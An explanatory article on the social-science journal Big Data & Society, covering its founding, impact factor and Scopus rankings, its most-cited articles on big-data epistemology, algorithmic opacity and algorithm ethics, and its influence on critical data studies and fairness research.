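# Big Data &amp; Society: its citation record and its influence on critical studies of AI

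## What is Big Data &amp; Society, and how does it rank among journals?

*Big Data & Society* is a peer-reviewed, open-access journal that publishes research, mostly from the social sciences, on how data, algorithms and AI change societies. The academic publisher Sage launched it in 2014, with the sociologist Evelyn Ruppert of Goldsmiths, University of London, as founding editor. Much of its content belongs to critical data studies, a field that treats data as something people and institutions make, and examines whose interests and power it serves. In 2022, the latest year with a confirmed figure, its Journal Impact Factor (roughly, the average number of citations a recent article receives in a year) was 8.5, the second highest among 110 interdisciplinary social science journals.

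These numbers measure only citations. A citation counts the same whether the article changed the citing author's argument or was mentioned in passing with ten others, so the journal's rank does not show whether it influenced anyone.

### Founding, editors and fees

Ruppert began drafting a proposal for the journal in 2012. In reflections that she and Zook published when the editorship changed hands, she recalls that social scientists had by then written so little about big data that it was hard even to identify editors, authors and reviewers for a launch issue. In an interview with the sociologist Mark Carrigan around the time of the launch, Ruppert said that peer reviewers of the proposal had scrutinised the term "Big Data" more than anything else, and that "Data & Society" had been one alternative title. The founders kept "Big Data" because it was popular and hyped, and using the term would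 let them contest the meaning that business, industry and government were giving it. The claims Ruppert wanted to contest included that large datasets had put an end to theory and that data could be "raw". She also objected to research that reduced the subject to analytics, storage and computation.

The editors capitalised "Big Data" to mark it as an object of debate, but never defined it. They wrote the journal's aims around "Big Data practices", the ways people produce, clean, link, analyse and act on data, so the remit does not tie the journal to the technology of 2014. By 2023, Ruppert's list of relevant practices included algorithms, AI and bots.

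The journal is published only in digital form. According to its website, its core content is research articles of up to 10,000 words, which three reviewers assess without knowing who wrote them. The editors review shorter commentaries. The journal also publishes editorials, multimedia demonstrations and guest-edited collections called special themes.

Big Data & Society is free to read. Authors could also publish for free for the first three years, but since 1 January 2020 the journal has charged $1,500 for each accepted research article. Authors without funding can ask Sage for a waiver, and commentaries, editorials, commissioned articles and everything in a special theme are exempt. Open access was still new in academic publishing when the journal adopted it, and author fees have since become the dominant business model. Ruppert had mixed feelings about the arrangement. In Ruppert's view,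 access to funding now decides who can publish, and the waivers do not fully solve that problem.

In January 2023 Ruppert handed the editorship to Matthew Zook, an economic geographer at the University of Kentucky who had been managing editor. Jennifer Gabrys, a sociologist at Cambridge, replaced Zook as managing editor, and Rocco Bellanova, Ana Valdivia and Jing Zeng joined as co-editors. According to the journal's editorial page, the team comes mainly from geography, sociology, media studies and the social study of science and technology, though Valdivia trained as a mathematician and computer scientist.

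### How the metrics work

The company Clarivate issues the Journal Impact Factor each year in its *Journal Citation Reports*. Each release carries data for the year before, so the 2023 release contains the impact factors for 2022. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2025) gives the formula, which for 2022 comes to this:

Impact factor for 2022 = citations made in 2022 to anything the journal published in 2020 and 2021 ÷ number of articles and reviews it published in 2020 and 2021

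The impact factor counts citations to editorials in its numerator but leaves the editorials themselves out of its denominator, so a journal with many short pieces can gain. How much *Big Data & Society* gains depends on how Clarivate classes its commentaries. Clarivate decides this for each section of a journal, based on features such as abstracts, length and reference lists.

A more serious difficulty is that the impact factor is a mean, so a few highly cited articles can raise it a lot. A hypothetical journal that published 150 articles in two years and received 900 citations to them in the third would have an impact factor of 900 ÷ 150 = 6.0. One more article, with 300 citations in that third year, would raise it by almost a third, to 1,200 ÷ 151, or about 7.9, even if the other 150 articles were cited no more than before.

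Citations are also unevenly distributed in real journals. Clarivate's *2024 Journal Performance Data for: Technology in Society* (2025) reports an impact factor of 12.5 for another journal in the same category as *Big Data & Society*, based on 6,683 citations to 534 articles and reviews. But the median research article had 7 citations, while the most-cited had 168 and 22 had none.

The invented journal is also roughly the same size as *Big Data & Society*, which reported that it had published over 300 items of all kinds by July 2020 and 400 a year later. Elsevier's Scopus database lists 363 of its research articles from 2014 to 2021, an average of about 45 a year. With so few articles in the denominator, one very highly cited paper noticeably raises the score.

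Elsevier uses Scopus to calculate CiteScore, a similar average over a longer period. It divides the citations that a journal's documents from four years received within those same four years by the number of documents. Source Normalized Impact per Paper (SNIP) adjusts for some fields citing far more than others, which CiteScore and the impact factor do not. It divides the citations per paper that a journal receives in one year for its papers of the previous three years by the citation potential of the field. Citation potential reflects how many recent references the papers citing the journal typically contain, so a citation from a field with short reference lists counts for more.

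### The impact factor record

*Big Data & Society* received its first impact factor when it entered Clarivate's Social Sciences Citation Index, as the journal reported in *BD&S accepted into the Social Sciences Citation Index with an Impact Factor* (2020). *BD&S is now leading the Social Sciences Interdisciplinary domain* (2021) followed a year later. For 2022, only *Technology in Society*, at 9.2, had a higher score among the category's titles in the Social Sciences Citation Index, according to a copy of Journal Citation Reports (2023) on the website of the University of Economics in Varna, Bulgaria. That file doesn't list ranks, so this placing comes from comparing the scores.

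| Year of the data | Released | Impact factor | Rank in Social Sciences, Interdisciplinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | July 2020 (announced) | 4.577 | 2nd of 108 |
| 2020 | July 2021 (announced) | 5.987 (five-year figure 8.118) | 1st of 110 |
| 2021 | 2022 | no confirmed figure | no confirmed figure |
| 2022 | 2023 | 8.5 | 2nd of 110 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 2024 to 2026 | no confirmed figure | no confirmed figure |

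Clarivate released the 2025 data on 17 June 2026. That edition covers 22,643 journals (Library Learning Space, 2026). There is no reliable open record of this journal's impact factor for 2025, or for 2021, 2023 or 2024. The latest confirmed figure is therefore 8.5 for 2022, which is three editions old.

The five-year impact factor is calculated like the ordinary one but covers articles from the previous five years, here 2015 to 2019. It is a good deal higher than the two-year figure of 5.987, so older articles were evidently drawing more citations per year than new ones. The launch articles of 2014 are too old to count towards this figure or any of the journal's two-year impact factors, the earliest of which covers articles from 2017 and 2018. The journal's most-cited early work therefore did not contribute directly to the rise shown in the table, though it may have helped the journal's reputation.

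Part of the rise in the journal's impact factor from 4.577 in 2019 to 5.987 in 2020 may come from a change in how Clarivate dates articles, so the two figures are less comparable than they look. With its 2021 release, Clarivate began to date some articles by when their final version first appeared online ("early access") instead of by the later issue. The rule applies only to articles that appeared early from 2020 onwards, so it affects the 2020 figure but not the 2019 one. It doesn't cover journals that publish each article once, with its final volume details, but these journals can still gain citations from early-access articles elsewhere, which Clarivate now counts in the earlier year.

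Impact factors also rose generally across the category. A score of 4.577 put *Big Data & Society* second in 2019, but the same score, rounded, would have tied for eighth among the category's titles in the Social Sciences Citation Index in 2022. Rank is therefore a better guide to the journal's standing than the 86 percent increase in its impact factor over three years. The journal stayed near the top of the category, moving from second to first and back to second.

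Tenth place in the 2022 data is not equivalent to tenth place in the 2023 data, because Clarivate changed which journals it ranks together. According to Semmelweis University Library, the 2023 release extended impact factors to journals in the Arts and Humanities Citation Index and the Emerging Sources Citation Index. For the 2022 data, Clarivate still ranked journals in the Social Sciences Citation Index separately. Starting with the 2023 data, it has ranked all journals in a category together, and Social Sciences, Interdisciplinary grew from 110 journals to 267, then to 271 for 2024.

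The merger makes little difference near the top, though, because the added journals have low scores. The highest-scoring of them in 2022 was *Palgrave Communications*, with 4.0, so *Big Data & Society* would also have been second in a combined ranking. *Technology in Society* went from first of 110 to second of 267, and its percentile fell from 99.5 to 99.4.

The remaining changes matter less. Since the 2022 data, Clarivate has shown impact factors to one decimal place instead of three, which produces more ties. Since the 2024 data, it has also left out citations to and from retracted papers, but this change came too late to affect any confirmed figure for this journal. Clarivate also corrects its data after each release, and Journal Citation Reports (2025) describes one round of corrections in October 2025. An earlier round may explain a small mismatch in the 2020 ranking. The journal announced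 that it was first of 110, while Clarivate's later record for *Technology in Society* lists 109 journals in the category.

Clarivate's Journal Citation Indicator, which compares each article with others of the same field, type and age, ranks the journals in a slightly different order. The average for a category is 1. *Big Data & Society* scored 3.43 for 2022, which means that its articles drew more than three times the expected number of citations. Three journals in the category scored higher, including *She Ji*, a design journal with an indicator of 4.42 but an impact factor of 2.0. *Big Data & Society* has a modest citation total. In 2022 it received 3,543 citations to everything it had published, compared with 9,254 for *Technology in Society*.

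### The Scopus record

Clarivate places the journal in a single, very mixed category, alongside journals on road accidents, happiness and patient education. Scopus places it in at least five categories, so its rank there depends on the category, even when the score is the same.

The Slovenian library network COBISS publishes SNIP values under the heading "Faktor vpliva" ("impact factor"), so readers may confuse them with Clarivate's measure. The figures below come from COBISS's *Faktor vpliva za serijsko publikacijo Big Data and Society za leto 2015* (2023) and its pages for 2020 and 2022. A dash marks a rank without a confirmed figure.

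| Scopus category | 2015 (SNIP 5.255) | 2020 (SNIP 2.960) | 2022 (SNIP 3.034) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 1st of 299 | 13th of 462 | 6th of 461 |
| Library and Information Sciences | 1st of 211 | – | 6th of 245 |
| Information Systems and Management | 3rd of 91 | 9th of 154 | 7th of 140 |
| Information Systems | 5th of 262 | 25th of 399 | 17th of 367 |
| Computer Science Applications | 8th of 560 | – | 32nd of 770 |

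In 2022 the same score put the journal in the top 1.3 percent of Communication and the top 5 percent of Information Systems and Management. Both ranks are correct, but the Communication rank is more flattering.

The fall in SNIP from 5.255 to about 3 is compatible with the rise in the impact factor. SNIP for 2015 draws on papers from 2012 to 2014, but the journal published its first papers in 2014, so the 2015 figure depends on a small batch of launch articles, an even smaller denominator than in the invented example. From 2020 to 2022, when each figure drew on three full years of papers, SNIP barely changed, but the journal rose seven places in Communication. When many journals have similar scores, a small difference in score can move a journal several places.

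The only available CiteScore figure is undated. A *List of journals indexed in the Scopus database* on the website of a university in Kazakhstan gives *Big Data & Society* a CiteScore of 10.9, ranking it 15th of 511 titles in Communication. The figure is probably from a year after 2022, because the SNIP listed beside it, 3.093, matches none of the three years above, and the category has about fifty more titles than it had in 2022.

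On the same list, the order of two similar journals depends on the metric. *New Media and Society*, an older Sage journal with overlapping interests, is ahead on CiteScore, at 12.7, but *Big Data & Society* is ahead on SNIP, at 3.093 to 2.588. The list also gives the share of each journal's documents from the period that were cited at least once, which is 94 percent for *New Media and Society* and 75 percent for *Big Data & Society*.

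## Which articles are cited most, and what do they argue?

Three early articles account for a large share of the citations to *Big Data & Society*. According to Exaly, a website that compiles citation counts, Rob Kitchin's *Big Data, new epistemologies and paradigm shifts* (2014) has the most, with 1,240. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) has 1,074, and *The ethics of algorithms* (2016), a review by Brent Mittelstadt and four colleagues, has 983. The fourth most-cited article has fewer than half as many citations as the third.

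| Article | Year | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchin, *Big Data, new epistemologies and paradigm shifts* | 2014 | 1,240 |
| Burrell, *How the machine 'thinks'* | 2016 | 1,074 |
| Mittelstadt and colleagues, *The ethics of algorithms* | 2016 | 983 |
| Lee, *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* | 2018 | 450 |
| Seaver, *Algorithms as culture* | 2017 | 447 |
| Lyon, *Surveillance, Snowden, and Big Data* | 2014 | 399 |
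| Sadowski, *When data is capital* | 2019 | 396 |
| Kitchin and McArdle, *What makes Big Data, Big Data?* | 2016 | 320 |
| Taylor, *What is data justice?* | 2017 | 299 |
| Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, *Algorithmic content moderation* | 2020 | 271 |

Exaly does not date these counts or name the database behind them. A copy of the page from May 2024 has the same figures for the leading articles, so the counts are at least two and a half years old and the totals are now higher. Burrell and Mittelstadt and colleagues are only 91 citations apart and may have changed places since, but the gap between them and the next article is much wider.

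### Kitchin on the "end of theory"

Kitchin, a geographer at Maynooth University in Ireland, asked whether big data had changed epistemology, the standards researchers use to decide what counts as knowledge. His definition of big data depended on how the data is collected as well as its volume. A national census is large, but it takes place every five or ten years and asks 30 or 40 fixed questions. Shop tills, phones and sensors record events continuously and in fine detail, and their operators often aim to cover everyone in a system. Much of this data is a by-product of other activities and wasn't collected to answer a research question.

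In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, claimed that data on this scale made the scientific method obsolete. Anderson argued that researchers no longer needed hypotheses or causal explanations, because statistical algorithms could find the patterns and "correlation is enough". Kitchin calls this view a new empiricism. Its supporters usually took their examples from retail. One chain searched 12 years of purchase records for products that customers tended to buy together, without starting from a theory about which ones those would be. It rearranged its shelves to match, and revenue per shopping cart rose by 16 percent in the first month of the trial.

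Kitchin finds four assumptions in the empiricist view and rejects all of them. The first is that big data can capture a whole domain. Kitchin replies that even a huge dataset is a sample, because what gets recorded depends on the platform, the categories its designers chose and the regulations it operates under. The second is that data can be analysed without prior theory. Kitchin replies that engineers build systems to capture some things and not others, and that the pattern-finding algorithms came out of earlier scientific work.

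The third assumption is that data need no interpretation, so any pattern in them is meaningful. Kitchin answers that people always interpret data within some framework, and that many correlations arise by chance. Searching for every possible association produces more of these chance correlations. For example, 1,000 unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs, and about 25,000 of those pairs would appear significant at the usual 5 percent threshold.

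Lastly, empiricists assume that anyone who understands statistics can interpret the results, whatever the subject. As a counterexample, Kitchin cites physicists who had begun to look for general laws of cities in large datasets. He argues that they often ignored two centuries of social science and that their models left out politics, culture and capital.

These objections apply more strongly to explanation than to pure prediction, since a shop can profit from a stable pattern without knowing its cause. Kitchin accepts that the techniques may be useful to practitioners, but he rejects the broader claim that they produce objective knowledge without theory. He thinks this claim spread in business because it helped data brokers, software vendors and consultants sell their services.

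For the sciences, he describes an alternative called data-driven science, which keeps theory but uses it at a different stage. Researchers draw on existing theory to decide which data to collect and which techniques to try. These choices rely on abduction, which means reasoning to the conclusion that makes most sense given what is already known, without claiming certainty. The researchers then search the data for patterns, and specialists discard the trivial or absurd ones. In the main departure from older practice, the remaining patterns become the hypotheses, which the researchers test in the ordinary deductive way. An environmental scientist might combine readings from weather stations, satellites and soil sensors, notice an unexpected relationship between two of them, and then design a separate test of it.

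Kitchin expected this approach to prevail in the natural sciences, but he did not expect a single new paradigm in the social sciences and humanities, where researchers disagree about whether statistical models can explain human life at all. For example, a map of the languages people tweet in can show where a city's ethnic communities are concentrated, but not how they formed or what effects the concentration has. In a post on the journal's blog that June, Kitchin (2014) predicted that big data would add to small, targeted studies without fully replacing them, partly because nobody would produce suitable big data for some questions.

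Kitchin recommends that social scientists who want to use big data follow critical GIS (a critical approach to digital mapping) and radical statistics. Researchers in these traditions use quantitative methods but are open about who produced the data, for what purpose, and how their own position affects the interpretation. He calls his discussion tentative. This proposal is less developed than his criticism of empiricism, and he does not work through a study that follows it.

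### Burrell on opacity

Kitchin focused mainly on how researchers use algorithms. Burrell examined algorithms that classify people and their messages, such as those for credit scoring, fraud detection and spam filtering. People affected by these classifications often cannot tell how the algorithm reached its result. Burrell argued that critics were using the word "opacity" for three different problems, each with its own remedy.

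One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy. A company may hide its algorithm from competitors, or from spammers and fraudsters who would learn how to evade it. Regulators can respond by requiring disclosure, if necessary to an independent auditor instead of the public. Another form is technical illiteracy. Most people cannot read code, so disclosure alone would not help them, and Burrell suggests teaching programming and computational thinking more widely.

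The third form of opacity comes from machine learning itself. A learning algorithm optimises over a very large number of variables at once, and the result need not resemble how people reason about the same task. Burrell supports this with two small systems whose code she could run and alter.

The first is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes an image as a grid of pixel brightnesses. Each unit in a middle, or "hidden", layer multiplies the brightnesses by its own weights and adds up the results. A final layer combines the units' outputs into a score for each digit from 0 to 9, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. The weights start random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce errors on labelled examples.

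Burrell displayed the weights of the network's hidden units as pictures. She found that the network recognised the digits without dividing the task into parts a person would name, such as detecting the two closed loops of an 8 or detecting horizontal bars.

Her second case is a spam filter. It disregards word order and grammar and treats an email as a collection of words, each with a weight learned from earlier messages:

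Spam score = sum of the weights of all listed words that appear in the email

If the score passes a threshold, the filter labels the email as spam. Burrell considers the "Nigerian 419" scam, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help or an advance payment. A person recognises the scam from its implausible story and its request for money or personal details. The filter has no representation of the story. Even an ordinary word such as "our" can raise an email's score if it was more common in the spam used for training than in the other training emails.

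The spam filter is the weaker of the two illustrations, since a short list of word weights is fairly easy to read. Burrell's argument depends on larger systems, where many thousands of words each contribute a little. Nobody can follow the whole calculation, and a list of the ten most heavily weighted words may leave out most of what decided a particular case. She warns that such a list is an incomplete explanation at best and false reassurance at worst.

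This is also why publishing the code does not remove the third form of opacity. The code of a learning system mostly sets out how to train it, and may be short and clear. The rule that sorts emails is in the weights, which depend on the training data. If a company published the weights and the data too, an expert could reproduce every decision exactly, but would have only a long series of multiplications and additions, with no reason that a person could assess or dispute.

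Burrell's suggestions for this third form are more modest. Engineers can use simpler models with fewer variables, though these are sometimes less accurate. Auditors can test a system's outputs for discrimination without understanding its internal workings. Institutions could decide not to use machine learning in some critical areas. This form is also a matter of degree, since research on interpreting neural networks has made some of their internal workings easier to understand.

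### Mittelstadt and colleagues on the ethics of algorithms

Mittelstadt and colleagues review the scattered academic literature on the ethics of algorithms and organise it around six concerns, including opacity. They focus on algorithms that make or support decisions and whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain.

The six concerns come from a simple account of what these algorithms do. An algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, and the conclusion prompts an action. Three concerns are epistemic: the evidence may be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided. Two are normative and relate to the action and its effects. The last, traceability, arises because many people and partly autonomous systems contribute to the result. A bank that uses an algorithm to approve or refuse loans could encounter all six.

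| Concern | Problem it leads to | In a loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | Unjustified actions | Customers of certain shops default more often on average, so the bank refuses an applicant who shops there. The correlation does not establish that this applicant would default. |
| Inscrutable evidence | Opacity | Neither the applicant nor the loan officer can see which data led to the refusal or how much each item counted. |
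| Misguided evidence | Bias | The training records come from years when the bank's staff treated some neighbourhoods unfairly, and the algorithm learns to do the same. |
| Unfair outcomes | Discrimination | The predictions are accurate, but the refusals fall mostly on one ethnic group. |
| Transformative effects | Loss of autonomy and privacy | Lenders sort the whole population into risk profiles, and people start to change where they shop or live to protect their scores. |
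| Traceability | Unclear moral responsibility | The bank, a software firm and a data broker all contributed to a wrongful refusal, and nobody can establish which of them caused it. |

Solving a problem with the evidence for a decision can leave a problem with its outcome. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that an action can be discriminatory because of its effect on a protected group, even when the evidence for it is conclusive, understandable and well founded. For example, a bank could give every applicant a full explanation and still discriminate, and more accurate data would not settle whether its policy was fair.

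In practice the categories overlap. Biased lending records are misguided evidence, but they also produce unfair outcomes, and an opaque model makes responsibility harder to trace. The map is based on published debate, so it covers what scholars had worried about by 2016. It doesn't show how common each problem is or which does the most harm.

Two of the five authors, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, returned to the subject in *The ethics of algorithms: key problems and solutions* (2021), written with Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues. The paper kept all six concerns and updated the discussion of each, because research had grown substantially since 2016. The largest change was that it also reviewed proposed solutions and offered guidance on governing the design, development and use of algorithms, whereas the 2016 review mainly classified problems.

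Besides the mismatch that Burrell described, they attribute opacity to more mundane causes, including badly organised code and data, a lack of tools for tracking them, and frequent updates to a model. They also note that transparency has drawbacks, since people who know exactly how a system works may be able to game it. They compare several statistical definitions of fairness that researchers had proposed, some of which conflict. In the loan example, a bank might have to choose between approving two groups at the same rate and applying the same risk threshold to both. The 2021 paper also uses "unwanted bias" where the earlier review had "bias", a narrower label that leaves room for deliberate adjustments to a model.

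### Data justice, perceptions of algorithms and content moderation

Three other articles in the top ten take up parts of this agenda. Min Kyung Lee's 2018 article (450 citations) reports an online experiment on four management decisions, each attributed to a human manager for some participants and to an algorithm for others. Participants rated the two as equally fair and trustworthy for assigning and scheduling work. For hiring and evaluating staff, they rated the algorithm as less fair and less trustworthy, partly because they thought it lacked intuition and judgement. Participants were reacting to written scenarios, so the experiment measured only their perceptions. Linnet Taylor's 2017 article (299) develops an account of data justice, meaning fairness in how people become visible, and how others represent and treat them, as a result of the data they produce. The account has three pillars: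 visibility, which includes representation and privacy; engagement with technology, including the freedom to refuse it; and protection from discrimination. Robert Gorwa, Reuben Binns and Christian Katzenbach (2020, 271 citations) examine how online platforms automate content moderation. They distinguish systems that match uploads against a database of known material from systems that predict whether new material breaks a rule, and compare their use on copyright, terrorism and toxic speech. They argue that even a well-optimised system could make moderation more opaque, complicate questions of fairness and obscure the political choices behind deciding what people may say.

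### Age, subject and the impact factor

Exaly's list favours older work, as any list of total citations does. Of the fifty articles, 32 appeared between 2014 and 2017, and these have about three quarters of the list's 11,306 citations. Articles by Kitchin, Burrell, and Mittelstadt and colleagues account for 29 percent of that total. Age only partly explains the differences, though, because seven other articles from 2014 are on the list and none has more than 399 citations.

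The three most cited articles also each offer a set of distinctions that authors in other fields can use without adopting the rest of the argument. A lawyer, a physician and a computer scientist can all cite Burrell for the claim that algorithms are opaque in more than one way. Among the top ten, only Lee's experiment and Kitchin and McArdle's study of 26 datasets mainly report new empirical findings.

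The topics changed over time. All eight articles from 2014 among the fifty have "Big Data" in their titles, but none of the eighteen from 2018 or later does. The later titles refer more often to algorithms, data justice, content moderation, AI and misinformation about COVID-19.

Citations to conceptual articles can be very brief. An author may cite Mittelstadt and colleagues in brackets, beside another reference, just to show that a literature on the ethics of machine learning exists. Data from Scite give a rough idea of how common this might be. The service uses the surrounding text to classify citations as supporting a claim, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. Researcher.Life's undated *Big Data and Society* page gives Scite's tally for 752 of the journal's articles, which includes 18,496 mentioning citations and only 172 supporting ones.

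That ratio does not prove that nearly all the citations are superficial, because Scite's "mentioning" category can include long, serious discussions of an article that present no evidence for or against it. Conceptual articles rarely contain a result that others could confirm, so few supporting citations are to be expected. Separating passing references from real use would require reading the citing passages.

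The most-cited articles have contributed less to the journal's impact factor than their citation totals suggest. The two-year figure for 2025 covers articles from 2023 and 2024, which include none of the fifty most cited. Eight of the fifty, including the one by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, count towards the latest confirmed figure, for 2022. Articles from 2014 and 2016 are too old for any of the journal's two-year figures, so none of the three most-cited articles has ever counted towards one. The articles by Burrell and by Mittelstadt and colleagues counted towards the five-year figure for 2020, and they probably help to explain why it was so much higher than the two-year figure.

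## How did the journal shape critical data studies, fairness research and AI ethics?

The evidence for the journal's influence is the founding texts it published, the work that cites it, and the researchers who write for both it and other venues. None of this alone proves that the journal changed thinking in a field. A founding text might otherwise have appeared in another venue, a citation may be a passing one, and a researcher who takes an idea from the journal to a conference might have taken it there anyway.

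### Critical data studies

The main questions of critical data studies were in print before the journal existed. In 2012 danah boyd and Kate Crawford published "Critical Questions for Big Data" in another journal, *Information, Communication & Society*. They described big data as a cultural and scholarly phenomenon as well as a technical one. They also called it partly a mythology, because many people believed that larger datasets gave more objective knowledge. They disputed this belief and warned that unequal access to data would create new divides.

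The geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher named the field in 2014. They called for a "critical data studies" at a conference of American geographers that April, and in May they published *What does a critical data studies look like and why do we care?* on the website of the journal *Society & Space*. They thought criticism of big data had been piecemeal, and they offered seven "provocations" for a more systematic approach. One was that data is never raw. For example, three people may "like" the same Facebook post out of agreement, sarcasm or pity, but an analyst who counts likes sees three identical responses. Another was that people could use data against its usual owners, as indigenous groups have done by making maps to support their land claims.

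*Big Data & Society* is unlikely to have prompted this call, since it had only just launched. The post's long reference list includes one article from the journal, a history of early spatial analysis by Trevor Barnes and Matthew Wilson that had not yet appeared.

In *Towards a contextual and inclusive data studies*, Taylor replied to Dalton and Thatcher on the *Society & Space* website, arguing that researchers must pay attention to the contexts in which people produce and use data. Dalton, Taylor and Thatcher (2016) then interviewed one another about the field's stakes and responsibilities in *Critical data studies*, published in *Big Data & Society*. The journal published Taylor's article on data justice a year later. All three had developed their ideas elsewhere, which suggests that the field influenced the journal at least as much as the reverse.

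Later in 2016 the journal published a special theme on critical data studies, edited by Andrew Iliadis and Federica Russo. It grew out of a 2015 workshop on the philosophy of information at University College London. The articles covered subjects as different as farming, policing, finance and epidemiology. *Introducing the Critical Data Studies Special Theme* (Iliadis and Russo, 2016) describes all the articles as focused on what Kitchin had called "data assemblages".

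A data assemblage is a body of data together with everything that shapes how people produce and use it. *Toward Critical Data Studies* (Kitchin and Lauriault, 2018) lists eleven groups of elements, including ways of thinking, money, laws, equipment, institutions and markets. Its main example is a national census. Laws govern how officials run the census, politicians argue over its cost, interest groups negotiate its questions, and thousands of workers carry it out. Companies and government departments then use the results for their own purposes.

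Even a single census question about ethnicity involves much of this assemblage, which a researcher who looked only at the published tables would miss. Campaigners in the UK have tried to stop the census undercounting Irish people, and campaigners in New Zealand wanted theirs to accept "New Zealander" as an ethnicity in place of "New Zealand European". Once a category exists, institutions organise their work around it and some people come to identify with it, which affects how they answer the next census. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a "looping effect". People can also resist, as Germans did when they boycotted the census in the 1980s.

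The concept is so inclusive that it is more useful as a checklist than as an explanation. Researchers can use it to decide where to look, but not to determine which of the eleven groups matters most in a given case. It also predates the special theme. An early version of Kitchin and Lauriault's account, *Towards Critical Data Studies*, had circulated as a working paper since the summer of 2014. Iliadis and Russo contributed by bringing scattered case studies together under a shared concept, in a journal that readers from many disciplines could read for free.

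The journal is more prominent in counts of publications and references than in this history. In *Mapeando la datificación*, Becerra, Mezzadra and Gambino (2025) analysed 904 English-language journal articles on "datafication", the process of turning areas of life into data. *Big Data & Society* published more of these articles than any other journal and was also the journal they cited most often.

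| Journal | Articles among the 904 | References to the journal in the 904 |
|---|---|---|
| *Big Data & Society* | 46 | 804 |
| *New Media & Society* | 27 | 753 |
| *Learning, Media and Technology* | 17 | 37 |
| *Television & New Media* | 16 | 206 |
| *International Journal of Communication* | 14 | 353 |
| *Surveillance & Society* | 14 | 305 |

*Big Data & Society* leads *New Media & Society* by only 7 percent in references, and the count relies on software that had to read inconsistently formatted reference lists, so Becerra and colleagues advise caution. But the lead is more impressive because *New Media & Society* is older and has published far more articles. The search terms probably favoured both journals, because most people who use the word "datafication" are critics of what it describes.

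Of the ten texts that these 904 articles cite most, only Sadowski's *When data is capital*, with 51 references, appeared in *Big Data & Society*. The most cited, with 120 references, is José van Dijck's 2014 article in *Surveillance & Society* on "dataism", the belief that data gives an objective record of human behaviour. Six of the ten are books. The journal's total therefore comes from moderate use of many articles, few of which are standard references in the field.

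The pattern is similar in social science research on big data in general. Boyd and Crawford's article is the most cited, though Kitchin's 2014 article in the journal is also among the leading references. Researchers in this field also heavily cite general science journals such as *Science* and *Nature*.

In *Critical Data Studies*, a guide to 413 of the field's terms and methods, Kitchin (2025) calls the journal "a key site of dissemination". Kitchin mentions it alongside two regular conferences, Data Power and Data Justice, and credits Dalton and Thatcher with naming the field. Kitchin wrote the journal's most-cited article and is not a neutral source, but even so credits the journal with spreading the field's work, not with starting it.

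### Fairness research

Fairness research has closer ties to computer science, and some of the journal's articles address engineers directly. In *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, Veale and Binns (2017) examined a practical problem with the statistical methods computer scientists were developing to detect and reduce discrimination. Most of these methods require data on sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or disability, which many organisations do not hold, for legal or commercial reasons.

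A model can discriminate by ethnicity even when ethnicity is left out of it. If a lender's model uses postcodes and ethnic groups live in different areas, the postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Without ethnicity data, the lender cannot tell whether this is happening.

Veale and Binns suggest that a trusted third party could hold the sensitive data. Suppose a lender receives 800 applications from a majority group and 200 from a minority. The lender sends its decisions to the third party, which matches them with the applicants' ethnicity and finds that the lender approved 480 majority applicants and 60 minority applicants. It reports approval rates of 60 and 30 percent, without revealing anyone's ethnicity. The third party could also help the lender train a new model that limits the gap between the two rates.

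The arrangement needs further safeguards. A lender that submitted two lists differing by one applicant could work out that person's ethnicity from the change in the rates. People would also have to trust the third party enough to give it the data.

Their other two proposals need no sensitive data. Organisations could share what they have learned about fairness problems on a collaborative online platform, which Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning* compares to Wikipedia. An organisation could also use exploratory analysis to find clusters of similar people in its data, check whether its model treats any cluster unusually, and investigate further. This could raise a suspicion of discrimination but not confirm it, because nobody would know who was in the cluster. Veale and Binns conclude that fairness problems depend on institutions and context,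 so engineers cannot treat them purely as optimisation problems.

Veale and Binns's paper reached researchers at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which is the main meeting for research on bias and accountability in automated systems. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), which McKane Andrus and colleagues presented there in 2021, cites it in brackets, with four other works, as an example of attempts to make the use of demographic data more private. The citation shows that Andrus and colleagues knew of the proposal, but not that it changed their argument.

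Veale co-authored one of the other four works, with Niki Kilbertus and others. It uses encryption to let an organisation check a model for fairness without seeing anyone's sensitive data. Because Veale presented this work on the same problem at a machine learning conference within a year of the journal article, the idea's spread may owe more to Veale than to the journal. The proposal also reached readers outside universities through a summary of the article by Privacy International, a campaign group. The summary is weak evidence of use, since it doesn't show that any lender set up such a third party.

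In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), Remi Denton and colleagues studied the history of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare image-recognition systems. Earlier critics had mostly examined what such datasets contained and whom they left out. Denton and colleagues instead studied the main texts about ImageNet's creation and impact to find out what its creators had taken for granted.

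"On the genealogy of machine learning datasets: A critical history of ImageNet" found three recurring patterns in what ImageNet's creators and users wrote. They assumed that progress came from gathering more data. They also assumed that computation could settle what an image means, although people can interpret the same photograph differently. Their accounts also made some of the work behind the dataset invisible. For instance, large numbers of online workers checked the labels, but users of the finished dataset see only the labels. Because the evidence comes from published texts, it shows more about how researchers justified the dataset than about how they behaved while making it.

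The journal was one of several outlets for this project. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) had already presented the research programme at a machine learning workshop, and *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) discussed datasets in the technology magazine *Logic*. The most public criticism of ImageNet also came before the journal article. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) traces the criticism of how the dataset categorises people to work from 2019 and 2020, some of it by Crawford. The journal article added a historical explanation to a controversy that others had started.

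There appears to be no published count of how often FAccT papers cite *Big Data & Society*, so the journal's overall influence on the conference is unknown. The nearest evidence is *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which mapped the citation links of 224 papers from the conference's first four years, 2018 to 2021. It identified research topics by finding groups of papers with many citations between them. The same kind of data could show which journals FAccT papers cite.

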